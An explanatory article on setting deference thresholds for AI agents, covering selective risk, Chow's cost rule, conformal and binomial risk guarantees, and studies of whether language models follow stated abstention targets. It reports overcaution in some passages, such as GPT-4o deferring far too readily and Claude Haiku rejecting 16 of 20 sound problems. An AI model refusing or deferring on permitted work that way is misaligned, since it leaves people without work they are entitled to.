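# Setting deference thresholds with statistical risk guarantees

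## What a deference threshold is and what a guarantee about it says

A deference threshold is the score above which an AI agent stops and asks, hands over or abstains instead of acting. Agents built on large language models now send messages, edit records and move money for the people who run them. A threshold divides these steps between the agent and the person, since checking every step would remove most of the benefit of having an agent and checking none would let all its mistakes through. Chow's rule, an early version of the idea from 1957, weighs the harm of an error against the harm of a refusal. Many later methods instead ask the user for an acceptable error rate and use past cases to find a threshold that keeps errors within it. The guarantees attached to these thresholds sound alike but differ a good deal in strength.

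A deference threshold is a cut-off on an uncertainty score, above which a decision passes from an agent to a mentor, the human or trusted system that takes over. When the agent proposes an action, a scoring procedure gives the proposal a score that rises with the estimated chance that the action is wrong or harmful. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places this check between the agent and the software that executes its tool calls, so that each proposal is checked before it can change anything outside the agent.

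Systems compute the score in different ways. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, sample five answers from the model and record how many agree. Other systems use the probability the model assigns to its own answer, or ask the model how sure it is. Many papers score confidence rather than uncertainty and let the agent act when the score is high, which is an equivalent rule. *GLiDE* (2026) points out that a threshold differs from a model's own "I don't know" because the model learns that reply in training, whereas the operator applies the threshold afterwards and can change it at any time.

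### An office agent in numbers

Suppose an office agent proposes 10,000 actions a month. Of these, 9,900 are routine emails and calendar entries, and 100 are payments to accounts the firm has never paid before. At the current threshold, the agent acts by itself in 8,000 cases and passes the other 2,000 to a clerk. Eighty of the 8,000 actions turn out to be wrong.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent acts by itself, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 80 out of 8,000, or 1%. Marginal risk is the rate of wrong actions over all cases, including those the agent handed over, here 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%. Marginal risk is therefore selective risk multiplied by coverage.

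The gap between selective and marginal risk, here 1% and 0.8%, widens quickly as coverage falls. An agent that acted in only 1,000 cases and got 80 of them wrong would have the same marginal risk of 0.8%, but 8% of its actions would be wrong. A ceiling on selective risk is also a ceiling on marginal risk, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. The reverse does not hold, so Khosravi and Huo treat the two as separate targets that need separate tests. An "error rate" below 1% could refer to either risk, depending on whether the denominator is all cases or only those in which the agent acted.

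Moving the threshold changes all three numbers. In the figures below, which are invented like the rest of the example, 300 of the 10,000 proposals are wrong.

| Threshold on the uncertainty score | Agent acts | Wrong actions | Coverage | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (never defers) | 10,000 | 300 | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.50 | 9,000 | 150 | 90% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
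| 0.30 | 8,000 | 80 | 80% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 5,000 | 30 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 12 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Tightening the threshold can only lower marginal risk or leave it unchanged, because it removes actions and adds none. Selective risk can rise, however, as it does in the last row, where it goes back up to 1.2% because the thousand proposals with the lowest scores happen to include a dozen errors that were scored as very safe.

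Measured curves behave better than that over most of their length. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) set a series of error targets for a classifier that sorts images into ten kinds of object. At a target of 6%, the classifier answered for 97.8% of the test images, and at 1% it still answered for 78.6%. The curve depends on the score as well as the classifier. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, using the probability of the top class as the score gave an error of 10% at 60% coverage, while a score based on randomly switching off parts of the same network gave an error of more than 20% at the same coverage.

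*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's coverage fell from 69.1% to 43.9% as the required confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, 250 of 251 autonomous decisions were already valid, so the stricter threshold could remove at most one invalid decision and mostly reduced how often the agent acted on its own. The paper describes these figures as outcomes on the evaluated runs, not as guarantees.

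### From past cases to a future error rate

An error rate observed on past cases is an estimate, and it can be lower than the true rate. Suppose the office will accept a selective risk of 1%, and the true risk at some threshold is 2%. Among 100 past actions below that threshold, there will be at most one error about 40% of the time, and the threshold will appear to meet the requirement. With 1,000 past actions, the chance of seeing ten errors or fewer drops to about 1%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that passes makes a mistaken pass more likely, because the search favours thresholds whose observed error rates were low by chance.

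Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested ways of picking the threshold on six datasets of moderation, safety and document-ranking decisions, with a cautious default action in place of a human mentor. Simple methods exceeded the target risk in roughly half of the settings where the test risk was defined, while a method with a finite-sample guarantee exceeded it in 7.8%.

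Methods of this second kind start from a calibration set, which is a set of past cases with known outcomes. The office might have its clerk review 1,000 old proposals and mark each one right or wrong. The data used to train the agent or its score must exclude these cases, because a score fitted to them would perform better on them than on new cases.

Applying results from the calibration set to the next case relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases without changing the probabilities. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) states that, as a consequence, the rank of the new score among the old ones is uniform. With 999 calibration cases, the new score is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places, so the chance that it is among the ten highest is exactly 1% (with ties broken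 at random). This argument holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, which explains much of its appeal.

The guarantee does depend on how the cases arose. Fifty proposals based on one misread email are closer to one case than to fifty. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, where they used an automatic judge to mark agents' work as failed or successful. Their data held many attempts at each of 32 tasks, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. A standard certificate, computed as if all attempts were independent, allowed the judge to decide 98% of the cases. When the researchers redrew the set of tasks, the error exceeded its limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the certificate allowed this in only 5%.

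That 5% is the second of two numbers the user chooses. The risk target α is the error rate the user will accept. The confidence parameter δ is the accepted probability of drawing a calibration sample that leads to a threshold with a true risk above α. If the office sets α at 1% and δ at 5%, at most one in twenty of the calibration samples it might have drawn may lead to a threshold with a true risk above 1%. δ is not a share of actions, and it does not measure the normal variation in monthly results. With a true risk of exactly 1%, 8,000 actions produce about 80 errors, give or take nine, so a month with 90 errors is not evidence that the guarantee has failed.

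### Four kinds of promise

The weakest common guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for picking a threshold so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This expectation averages over both the calibration set and the new case, and exchangeability is enough to prove the guarantee. In one test, the loss was the fraction of growth tissue that a program missed in images of the gut, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits therefore had losses above 10%, since the average was so close to the target relative to the spread.

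A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets may not hold for the threshold a user gets from a single set. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) quantify this risk in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* for prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers meant to contain the right one. With 500 calibration cases and a target miss rate of 10%, there is a 48% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a true miss rate above the target, though usually only slightly above it.

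The second promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples, the true risk of the chosen threshold is at most α. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) defines it this way, suggests 10% as a representative δ, and assumes independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. *TRAQ* (2023), a paper on question answering, calls this kind of guarantee stronger than the average kind. It is generally more useful to someone with a single calibration set, though neither kind implies the other at the same α. The definition doesn't limit the risk in the remaining fraction δ of samples, so with α at 1% and δ at 10% it would by itself permit an average risk of almost 11%.

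A third guarantee makes no assumptions about the data but covers only the long-run average. Gibbs and Candès adjust their method after every outcome, making it more cautious after a miss and less cautious after a success, and prove that the long-run share of misses approaches α on any sequence. An office agent that made 400 errors in its first week and almost none for the rest of the year could still end the year on target. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that requiring the gap between the running average and the target to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds makes the method's moment-to-moment rate less accurate, even on well-behaved data where a fixed procedure would have done fine.

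The strictest guarantee covers every moment of one deployment. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays within the target at all time steps simultaneously. This matters when recalibrating as data come in. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a correction designed for one fixed sample size is reapplied as the sample grows, the risk will exceed the target infinitely often.

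Khosravi and Huo want the same kind of protection for the errors that actually occur. In their running example, a hospital's contract caps flagged answers at 5% of those released. The cap is evaluated continuously, so a good quarterly average cannot make up for a bad first week. Their bound holds at all times simultaneously, even if the model changes during use, as long as the drift stays within limits. It includes a slack term that shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers, so the bound is loosest at the start, when the hospital is most anxious.

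### What the error count and the ranking leave out

All four guarantees apply only to error as someone has defined and measured it. Khosravi and Huo state that theirs holds with respect to an automatic checker of dosages, contraindications and citations, and that harms outside the checker's scope need other safeguards. If the office logs an error only when a recipient complains, a confidential file sent to the wrong person who never replies counts as a success, whatever the values of α and δ. Plain error counts also ignore severity, so a selective risk of 1% is the same whether the 80 errors are in calendar entries or in payments. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a search that is easy to repeat and a transfer that nobody can reverse, each with a 20% chance of error.

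The other limit is how well the scores rank proposals. A threshold divides proposals into those above and those below, so only their order matters. Doubling every score and the threshold leaves the same proposals on each side. Gan and colleagues prove that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the coverage certified by their method unchanged. Recalibration, the usual remedy for an overconfident model, therefore cannot help a judge that ranks badly. In their tests, four of six configurations of leading commercial models certified no coverage.

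Better ordering does help. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, ranking actions by the chance of failure multiplied by the severity of the consequences, rather than by the chance of failure alone, cut the harm-weighted area under the risk–coverage curve by 49%. A good ordering is hard to get for language-model agents. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

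Even a score that ranks cases well overall misplaces some. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that models with an option to abstain may still make wrong predictions with high confidence. In the office, these are the dozen errors that remain at a threshold of 0.02. Suppose one of them is a payment, scored 0.01, on a forged invoice that looks genuine. Only a threshold below 0.01 would stop it, and the clerk would then have to handle more than nine-tenths of the month's work by hand.

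## Chow's rule for weighing errors against refusals (1957 onward)

The first deference thresholds were for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can classify a smudged letter and risk misreading it, or refuse the letter and leave it to a person. In December 1957 C. K. Chow published his rule as part of a design for an optimum character reader. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate and the refusal rate depend on each other. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers and remarked that character recognition, by then a mature commercial product, had started out with ad hoc techniques that did not use the theory.

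### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a wrong action costs C, that handing the case to the mentor costs c, and that a right action costs nothing. If the proposed action has probability p of being wrong, acting costs p × C on average. Deferring costs c in any event. Acting is cheaper when p × C < c, so the agent should act only if

p < c/C.

The rule takes the option with the lower expected cost in each case. Because the total expected cost is the sum of the expected costs of the individual cases, no other rule with the same information can do better. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a refusal, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

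Take C = 50 and c = 1. The threshold is 1/50, and the agent acts when the chance of error is below 2%.

This assumes a mentor who never errs. If the mentor gets 0.5% of cases wrong, and those mistakes cost the same 50, a handover costs 1 + 0.005 × 50 = 1.25, and the threshold rises to 1.25/50, or 2.5%. In general the threshold is c/C plus the mentor's error rate. An error cost of one million with a perfect mentor gives a threshold of one in a million, and the agent will ask almost every time, since hardly any score can vouch for a risk that small. With the fallible mentor the threshold stays just above 0.5% however large C becomes, because asking someone who errs once in 200 cases is no protection against a smaller risk. (The relevant figure is the mentor's error rate on the case at hand, which may be worse than the average if the agent passes on the hard ones.)

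### The threshold as a slope

Chow's second result concerns the trade-off between errors and refusals. His error rate is the marginal risk, and his reject rate is one minus coverage. Lower the threshold slightly from t. The cases that now go to the mentor all have an error probability of about t, so each hundred of them would have produced 100 × t errors. Writing E for the error rate and R for the reject rate,

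dE/dR = −t.

The threshold t is therefore the negative of the trade-off curve's slope. Since t falls as the agent becomes more cautious, each further refusal removes fewer errors than the one before. The best stopping point is where the errors removed per refusal have dropped to c/C. If the probabilities are correct, an operator can also use this relation to compute the error rate from the reject rates at different thresholds, without marking any outcomes as right or wrong.

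The office agent's figures from the previous section illustrate the slope. The costs below assume C = 50, c = 1 and a clerk who makes no mistakes.

| Threshold on the uncertainty score | Handed over | Wrong actions | Errors removed per 100 further handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (never defers) | 0 | 300 | – | 15,000 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 150 | 15 | 8,500 |
| 0.30 | 2,000 | 80 | 7 | 6,000 |
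| 0.10 | 5,000 | 30 | 1.7 | 6,500 |
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 12 | 0.45 | 9,600 |

Handovers are worthwhile as long as every 100 of them remove more than two errors. Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 removes seven errors per 100 extra handovers, but lowering it again to 0.10 removes only 1.7, so 0.30 has the lowest total cost of the five settings. If an operator applied the 2% threshold directly to the score, with a cut-off of 0.02, the total cost would be 9,600 instead of 6,000. Chow's rule applies to the real chance of error, which a raw score can estimate poorly. The scores here are not probabilities, and proposals scored between 0.10 and 0.30 go wrong only 1.7% of the time.

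### When nobody can state the costs

The ratio is easy to find when both costs are in money. If a handover costs two pounds of the clerk's time and a wrong calendar entry costs ten, the agent should act on calendar entries up to an error probability of 20%. For an unrecoverable payment of 20,000 pounds, the threshold falls to 0.01%. One agent therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of action, and someone has to estimate the loss for each.

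Other harms have no price. Suppose a mistake would send a personnel file to the wrong person, and a handover takes the clerk three minutes. A threshold of 2% implies that the firm would accept 50 handovers, or two and a half hours of the clerk's time, to prevent one such leak. A manager can at least accept or reject that trade, but two reasonable managers could differ tenfold, and no record of past cases would show which was right. The consequences also fall on different people, since the firm pays for the clerk while the employee suffers the leak. Fixing an acceptable error rate instead doesn't entirely avoid this judgement, because any threshold on p is the one Chow's rule would choose for some ratio of costs.

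### Misestimated probabilities and several thresholds

Even with agreed costs, Chow's proof needs exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows how the rule can fail when the probabilities are estimated with error. If the office agent's score understates the risk of payments and overstates the risk of emails, a payment with a true error probability of 4% might be estimated at 1%, and an email with a true probability of 1% might be estimated at 4%. At a threshold of 2%, the agent makes the payment and hands over the email, when it should do the reverse. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because any value that lets the email through also lets the payment through.

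They propose a separate threshold for each class. A limit of 0.5% for payments and 5% for emails would treat both cases correctly. To find the values, Fumera and colleagues start with thresholds so lenient that the classifier refuses nothing, then tighten them step by step, each time choosing the change that gains the most accuracy per additional refusal, until refusals reach a set maximum. The procedure may miss the best combination. They report a proof that, for any refusal rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. This is expected, since setting all the thresholds equal reproduces Chow's rule, so the method's value depends on how much accuracy it gains.

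Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each class on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Two classifiers sorted the pixels into sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. With refusal rates of up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same test pixels they used to report accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a sample better than one can, so some of the advantage might disappear on new pixels. The argument against a single threshold does not depend on this experiment.

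### Chow's rule in a model's instructions

A language model faces Chow's choice whenever it could reply "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests lead models to guess, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. An error is then penalized as much as a refusal, so c/C equals 1 and any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

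They propose that each test state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q > t.

This is Chow's rule with costs measured relative to a right answer. Saying "I don't know" loses the one point a right answer would earn, so c = 1. A mistake loses that point and also incurs the penalty, so C = 1 + t/(1−t) = 1/(1−t). The ratio c/C is therefore 1 − t, so the model should answer when its chance of error is below 1 − t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9, though the paper mistakenly prints 2 for the second. The office's costs of 50 and 1 correspond to a target of 0.98 and a penalty of 49.

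Kalai and colleagues concede that matching penalties to real harm is impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For a test, they accept arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them. One model can then perform best at every target. If the penalties are unstated, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold model under others. A firm that deploys an agent must still choose its target t and cannot do so arbitrarily, and it also needs a model that follows the target it is given.

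### Whether models follow a stated target

The wording of such instructions affects how often models abstain more than the number does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but it also changed by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions under the same format.

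Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the target. On a scale where following the target perfectly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, they averaged 0.037. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a model that never answers.

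Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came closer to studying deference itself. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, four-option multiple-choice questions and told it to ask an oracle for advice whenever its confidence fell below T%. GPT-4o asked more often as T rose, but it asked far too readily. When its confidence, measured beforehand, was 80%, it was as likely to ask as to answer at a T of about 46. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a T of 10, even though a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, hardly reacted to the same instruction until the researchers rephrased it.

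Stating payoffs instead of a target gives similar results. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, asked for a confidence figure, and in the full version added five principles about truthfulness and humility. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it guess, which showed whether its answer would have been right. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini under extreme payoffs, along with the threshold from Chow's rule, which is the probability of being right above which the model should answer.

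| Right / wrong / abstain | Chow's rule: answer if q exceeds | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be right answers given | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions, even though abstaining earned 40 points and an answer could earn at most 1. The payoffs influenced the model, but it was not computing expected scores.

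The full I-CALM prompt still made the models better at selecting which questions to decline. Averaged over three models, an index of how well abstentions singled out errors was 28.7% higher with the prompt than with the best alternative at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini alone, dropping the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better, leaving 32.3% errors among the remaining answers, against 35.5% with the prompt.

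More caution can also lead a model to reject cases it should accept. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a prompt with a 90% target led several Claude models to reject more of the flawed engineering problems, but it also led the smaller Haiku model to flag 16 of 20 sound ones.

### Training models to obey the target

If prompting falls short, training might work, and the obvious reward is the score itself. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model this way, with a random t drawn for each question, stated in the prompt, and used to set the penalty. The trained model's refusals and false answers hardly varied with t.

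*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the replies in a group are abstentions and half are wrong answers, the rewards are 0 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 0 and −9 with a penalty of 9. After normalization, abstentions become +1 and wrong answers −1 in both cases, so the model gets the same training signal at either confidence target. Only groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and such groups were rare.

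He and colleagues drop the division, but the penalty then grows without limit as the target nears 1, and questions with high targets dominate the training. To correct this, they multiply all three rewards by a factor that shrinks at high targets, and they phase the factor in gradually. Because the factor is positive and the same for all three rewards, it doesn't change which choice is better, so the rule remains "answer if q > t".

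They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with targets between 0 and 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the earlier methods showed almost no change. On competition mathematics, the abstention rate rose steadily even when the target increased in steps of 0.01.

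The model responds to the target but does not reliably meet it, reaching 81% against a target of 90%. The gap is widest on questions the model is least able to answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which it could answer about 5%, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.381 over the ten targets tested. The average shortfall was 0.389 with ordinary training, and would have been 0.45 for a model whose every answer was wrong. A version with 30 billion parameters did little better (0.368). He and colleagues note that accuracy above the target follows from ideal behaviour but is not guaranteed in practice.

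Moon's own training experiment went worse. It used a lighter method and only two targets, 0.5 and 0.9, on a 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.3, which was not one of the training targets, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A second run with four targets corrected this ordering. In both runs, though, adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered at a target of 0.75 from at most 5% to about 93%.

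A threshold outside the model avoids these reversals, because raising it can only remove answers. Moon applied such a threshold to the same model's estimate of whether its answer was right, after correcting that estimate on questions with known answers. At a target of 0.75, this method scored worse than never answering when the correction used 100 questions, but better when it used 200.

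## Fixing the error rate instead of the costs (2005 to 2017)

Chow's rule requires a cost for each refusal. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, ran simulations with such costs and noticed that they strongly affected how many cases a classifier refused, so anyone who guesses the cost is largely guessing the mentor's workload. Pietraszek therefore proposed two problems that don't require specifying this cost.

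The first problem caps refusals and minimizes the cost of errors per case answered. It suits a mentor with limited time. If 10,000 proposals arrive each month and the clerk can review 2,000, the agent may hand over at most 20%. The second problem caps the cost of errors per case answered and minimizes refusals. Pietraszek's example is a medical test whose error cost must be reduced to a level the user has chosen. Neither problem requires a cost for refusals, but both still require the relative costs of false alarms and missed cases.

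Pietraszek tried both caps on 15 public datasets with a simple classifier, in 180 runs each. With the cap on refusals, the classifier had a significantly lower error cost than the best classifier without refusals in 179 runs, and the share it refused differed from the requested share by 7.8% of that share on average. The cap on errors was harder to meet, as the cost reduction differed from the requested one by 31% on average, with a standard deviation of 118%. The average difference was on the safe side, but many individual runs were far from what the user asked for.

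In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) remarked that most such work by engineers, including Pietraszek's, offered no guarantee on the error rate. They wanted a system that takes an error limit, such as 2%, and a small sample, and returns a classifier that very probably stays within the limit on new cases while answering as many of them as possible.

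El-Yaniv and Wiener began by requiring zero errors, assuming that the data has no noise and that one of the candidate rules is always right. The safe strategy is to answer only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. With a finite list of rules, the guaranteed upper bound on the refusal rate shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training cases. With an infinite list, the learner can be forced to refuse every case. Even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line, they constructed a distribution on which this happens to any learner that guarantees zero errors. A usable error target therefore generally has to be above zero.

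### Three problems with one kind of answer

This work led to the problem of maximising coverage while keeping selective risk at or below α. The problem is still current. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls choosing a threshold this way the central calibration problem for models that may abstain.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the best rule has the same form whether the user fixes costs (as in Chow's problem), a risk target or a minimum coverage. The rule acts when the conditional risk, which is the true probability of error on a case, is below some threshold, and defers when it is above. Only the way of setting the threshold differs. The proof assumes that the conditional risk is known for every case.

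| The user fixes | The rule then seeks | The threshold on conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error C and of a refusal c | Lowest expected cost | c/C |
| Selective risk of at most α | Highest coverage | α plus a margin of zero or more |
| A minimum coverage | Lowest selective risk | The point at which the required share of cases lies below it |

The margin in the second row comes from averaging. With a target of 5%, a case with a 2% chance of error is three percentage points under the target, which leaves room to accept some cases above it. A case with a 10% chance uses five points of that room. To act as often as possible, the agent should accept cases from lowest to highest risk until the average reaches the target. The last case it accepts is then usually riskier than the target. If many cases have exactly the threshold risk, accepting all of them may push the average over the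 target, so the best rule picks at random which ones to accept.

### The riskiest accepted case

Suppose an agent's cases fall into three equally common groups with error rates of 0.5%, 2% and 10%, which average 4.2%. Under a 5% target, the agent may act on all of them, including the third group, whose error rate is twice the target. The table shows the effect of lowering the target.

| Risk target α | The agent acts on | Coverage | Risk of the riskiest accepted cases |
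|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All three groups | 100% | 10% |
| 4% | The first two and 11/12 of the third | 97% | 10% |
| 3% | The first two and half of the third | 83% | 10% |
| 1.25% | The first two | 67% | 2% |
| 1% | The first and half of the second | 50% | 2% |

If the target is cut from 5% to 3%, the agent still acts on half of the third group, where one case in ten goes wrong. If a manager thinks an error costs 30 times as much as a handover, Chow's rule says the agent should defer whenever the chance of error is above 3.3%, which excludes the whole third group. To get the same result with a risk target, the manager would have to set it at 1.25%, which matches neither the cost ratio nor any group's error rate.

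The mix of cases also matters. If the first group becomes four times as common, the overall error rate drops to 2.3%, and under a 3% target the agent may act on all of the third group instead of half. Those cases are as risky as before, but the additional easy cases lower the average. A user who wants to limit the risk of every case needs a threshold on the conditional risk itself, which requires the same trustworthy probabilities as Chow's rule.

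### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

An operator rarely has those probabilities. Operators usually have a trained model, a score of unknown quality and a sample of cases with known outcomes, and the method that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017 starts from these. Their example of a cost that nobody can sensibly state is the cost of a self-driving system handing control back to the driver. They ask the user for a risk target α and a confidence parameter δ instead of costs.

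Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, works as follows.

1. Sort the m calibration cases by the model's confidence.
2. Place the threshold at the middle case, accept every case with at least that much confidence, and count the accepted cases n and the errors k among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk at this threshold.
4. If b is below α, move the threshold halfway towards the less confident cases, so that the model answers more often. Otherwise move it halfway towards the more confident ones.
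5. Repeat until the search has tested log₂ m thresholds, rounded up, and return the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound in the third step is the value of b that solves

Σ (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer among n cases when the true error rate is b. The solution is the highest error rate at which this probability is at least δ. Higher rates are ruled out because they would make so few errors too unlikely. The bound still holds even though the number of accepted cases is random. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which applies the same bound to language models, sorts cases into refused, accepted and right, and accepted and wrong. Given how many cases a fixed threshold accepts, the number of wrong ones follows the binomial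 distribution in the formula.

When there are no errors, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ. For 1,000 accepted cases with no errors and δ = 0.001, b = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.7%. These cases therefore cannot support a target of 0.5% at this level of confidence. A target of 0.1% would take about 6,900 accepted cases with no errors.

The bound is valid even when the score is poor, but the classifier may then have to refuse nearly every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that if the score is badly skewed, the returned bound can be far from the target, so a user has to check the bound before relying on the threshold.

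### Paying for the search

Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of thresholds tested, because a search over many thresholds favours those that did well by chance. Their binary search tests 13 thresholds for 5,000 calibration cases. In the example with 1,000 accepted cases and no errors, dividing δ by 13 raises the bound from 0.69% to 0.94%. Testing a threshold at each of the 5,000 cases would raise it to 1.5%.

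The proof that 13 is the right divisor has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance. The errors found at one step determine which threshold the search tests next, so the search could end up at almost any of the 5,000. This matters less when the true risk rises steadily with coverage, because the search can then first go wrong only at one of the few thresholds it would test if it used the true risks. It matters more when the risk rises again at low coverage, as it did for the office agent.

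Later papers avoid the problem by fixing more before they look at the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* fixes a finite grid of thresholds in advance. Splitting δ evenly over a fine grid is safe but stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases and so have correlated errors. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) calls the even split overly conservative and uses simulation to account for the overlap.

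*CascadeFilter* (2026), which sets pairs of thresholds for filtering data cheaply, fixes the order of the tests instead. It tests each sequence of settings from the strictest to the most lenient and stops at the first failure. Every test in a sequence can then use the full δ, rather than δ divided by the number of tests. To approve any unsafe threshold, the procedure must first approve the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. A finer grid therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee. However, few cases are confident enough to count early in the sequence, and one unlucky failure there stops the procedure before it reaches any good thresholds further along. Zong and colleagues reduce this danger by starting the sequence from several points chosen beforehand.

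Some researchers openly skip the correction. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans all the calibration scores with bounds meant for a single threshold, so it offers no finite-sample guarantee, only results on held-out data.

### What the 2017 experiments showed

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. They chose the threshold on half of each validation set and checked it on the other half. Each half had about 5,000 images for the two CIFAR datasets and about 25,000 for ImageNet. On ImageNet they also counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five top-ranked labels.

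| Task | Network | Risk target | Coverage on test images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, best guess | ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.79% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

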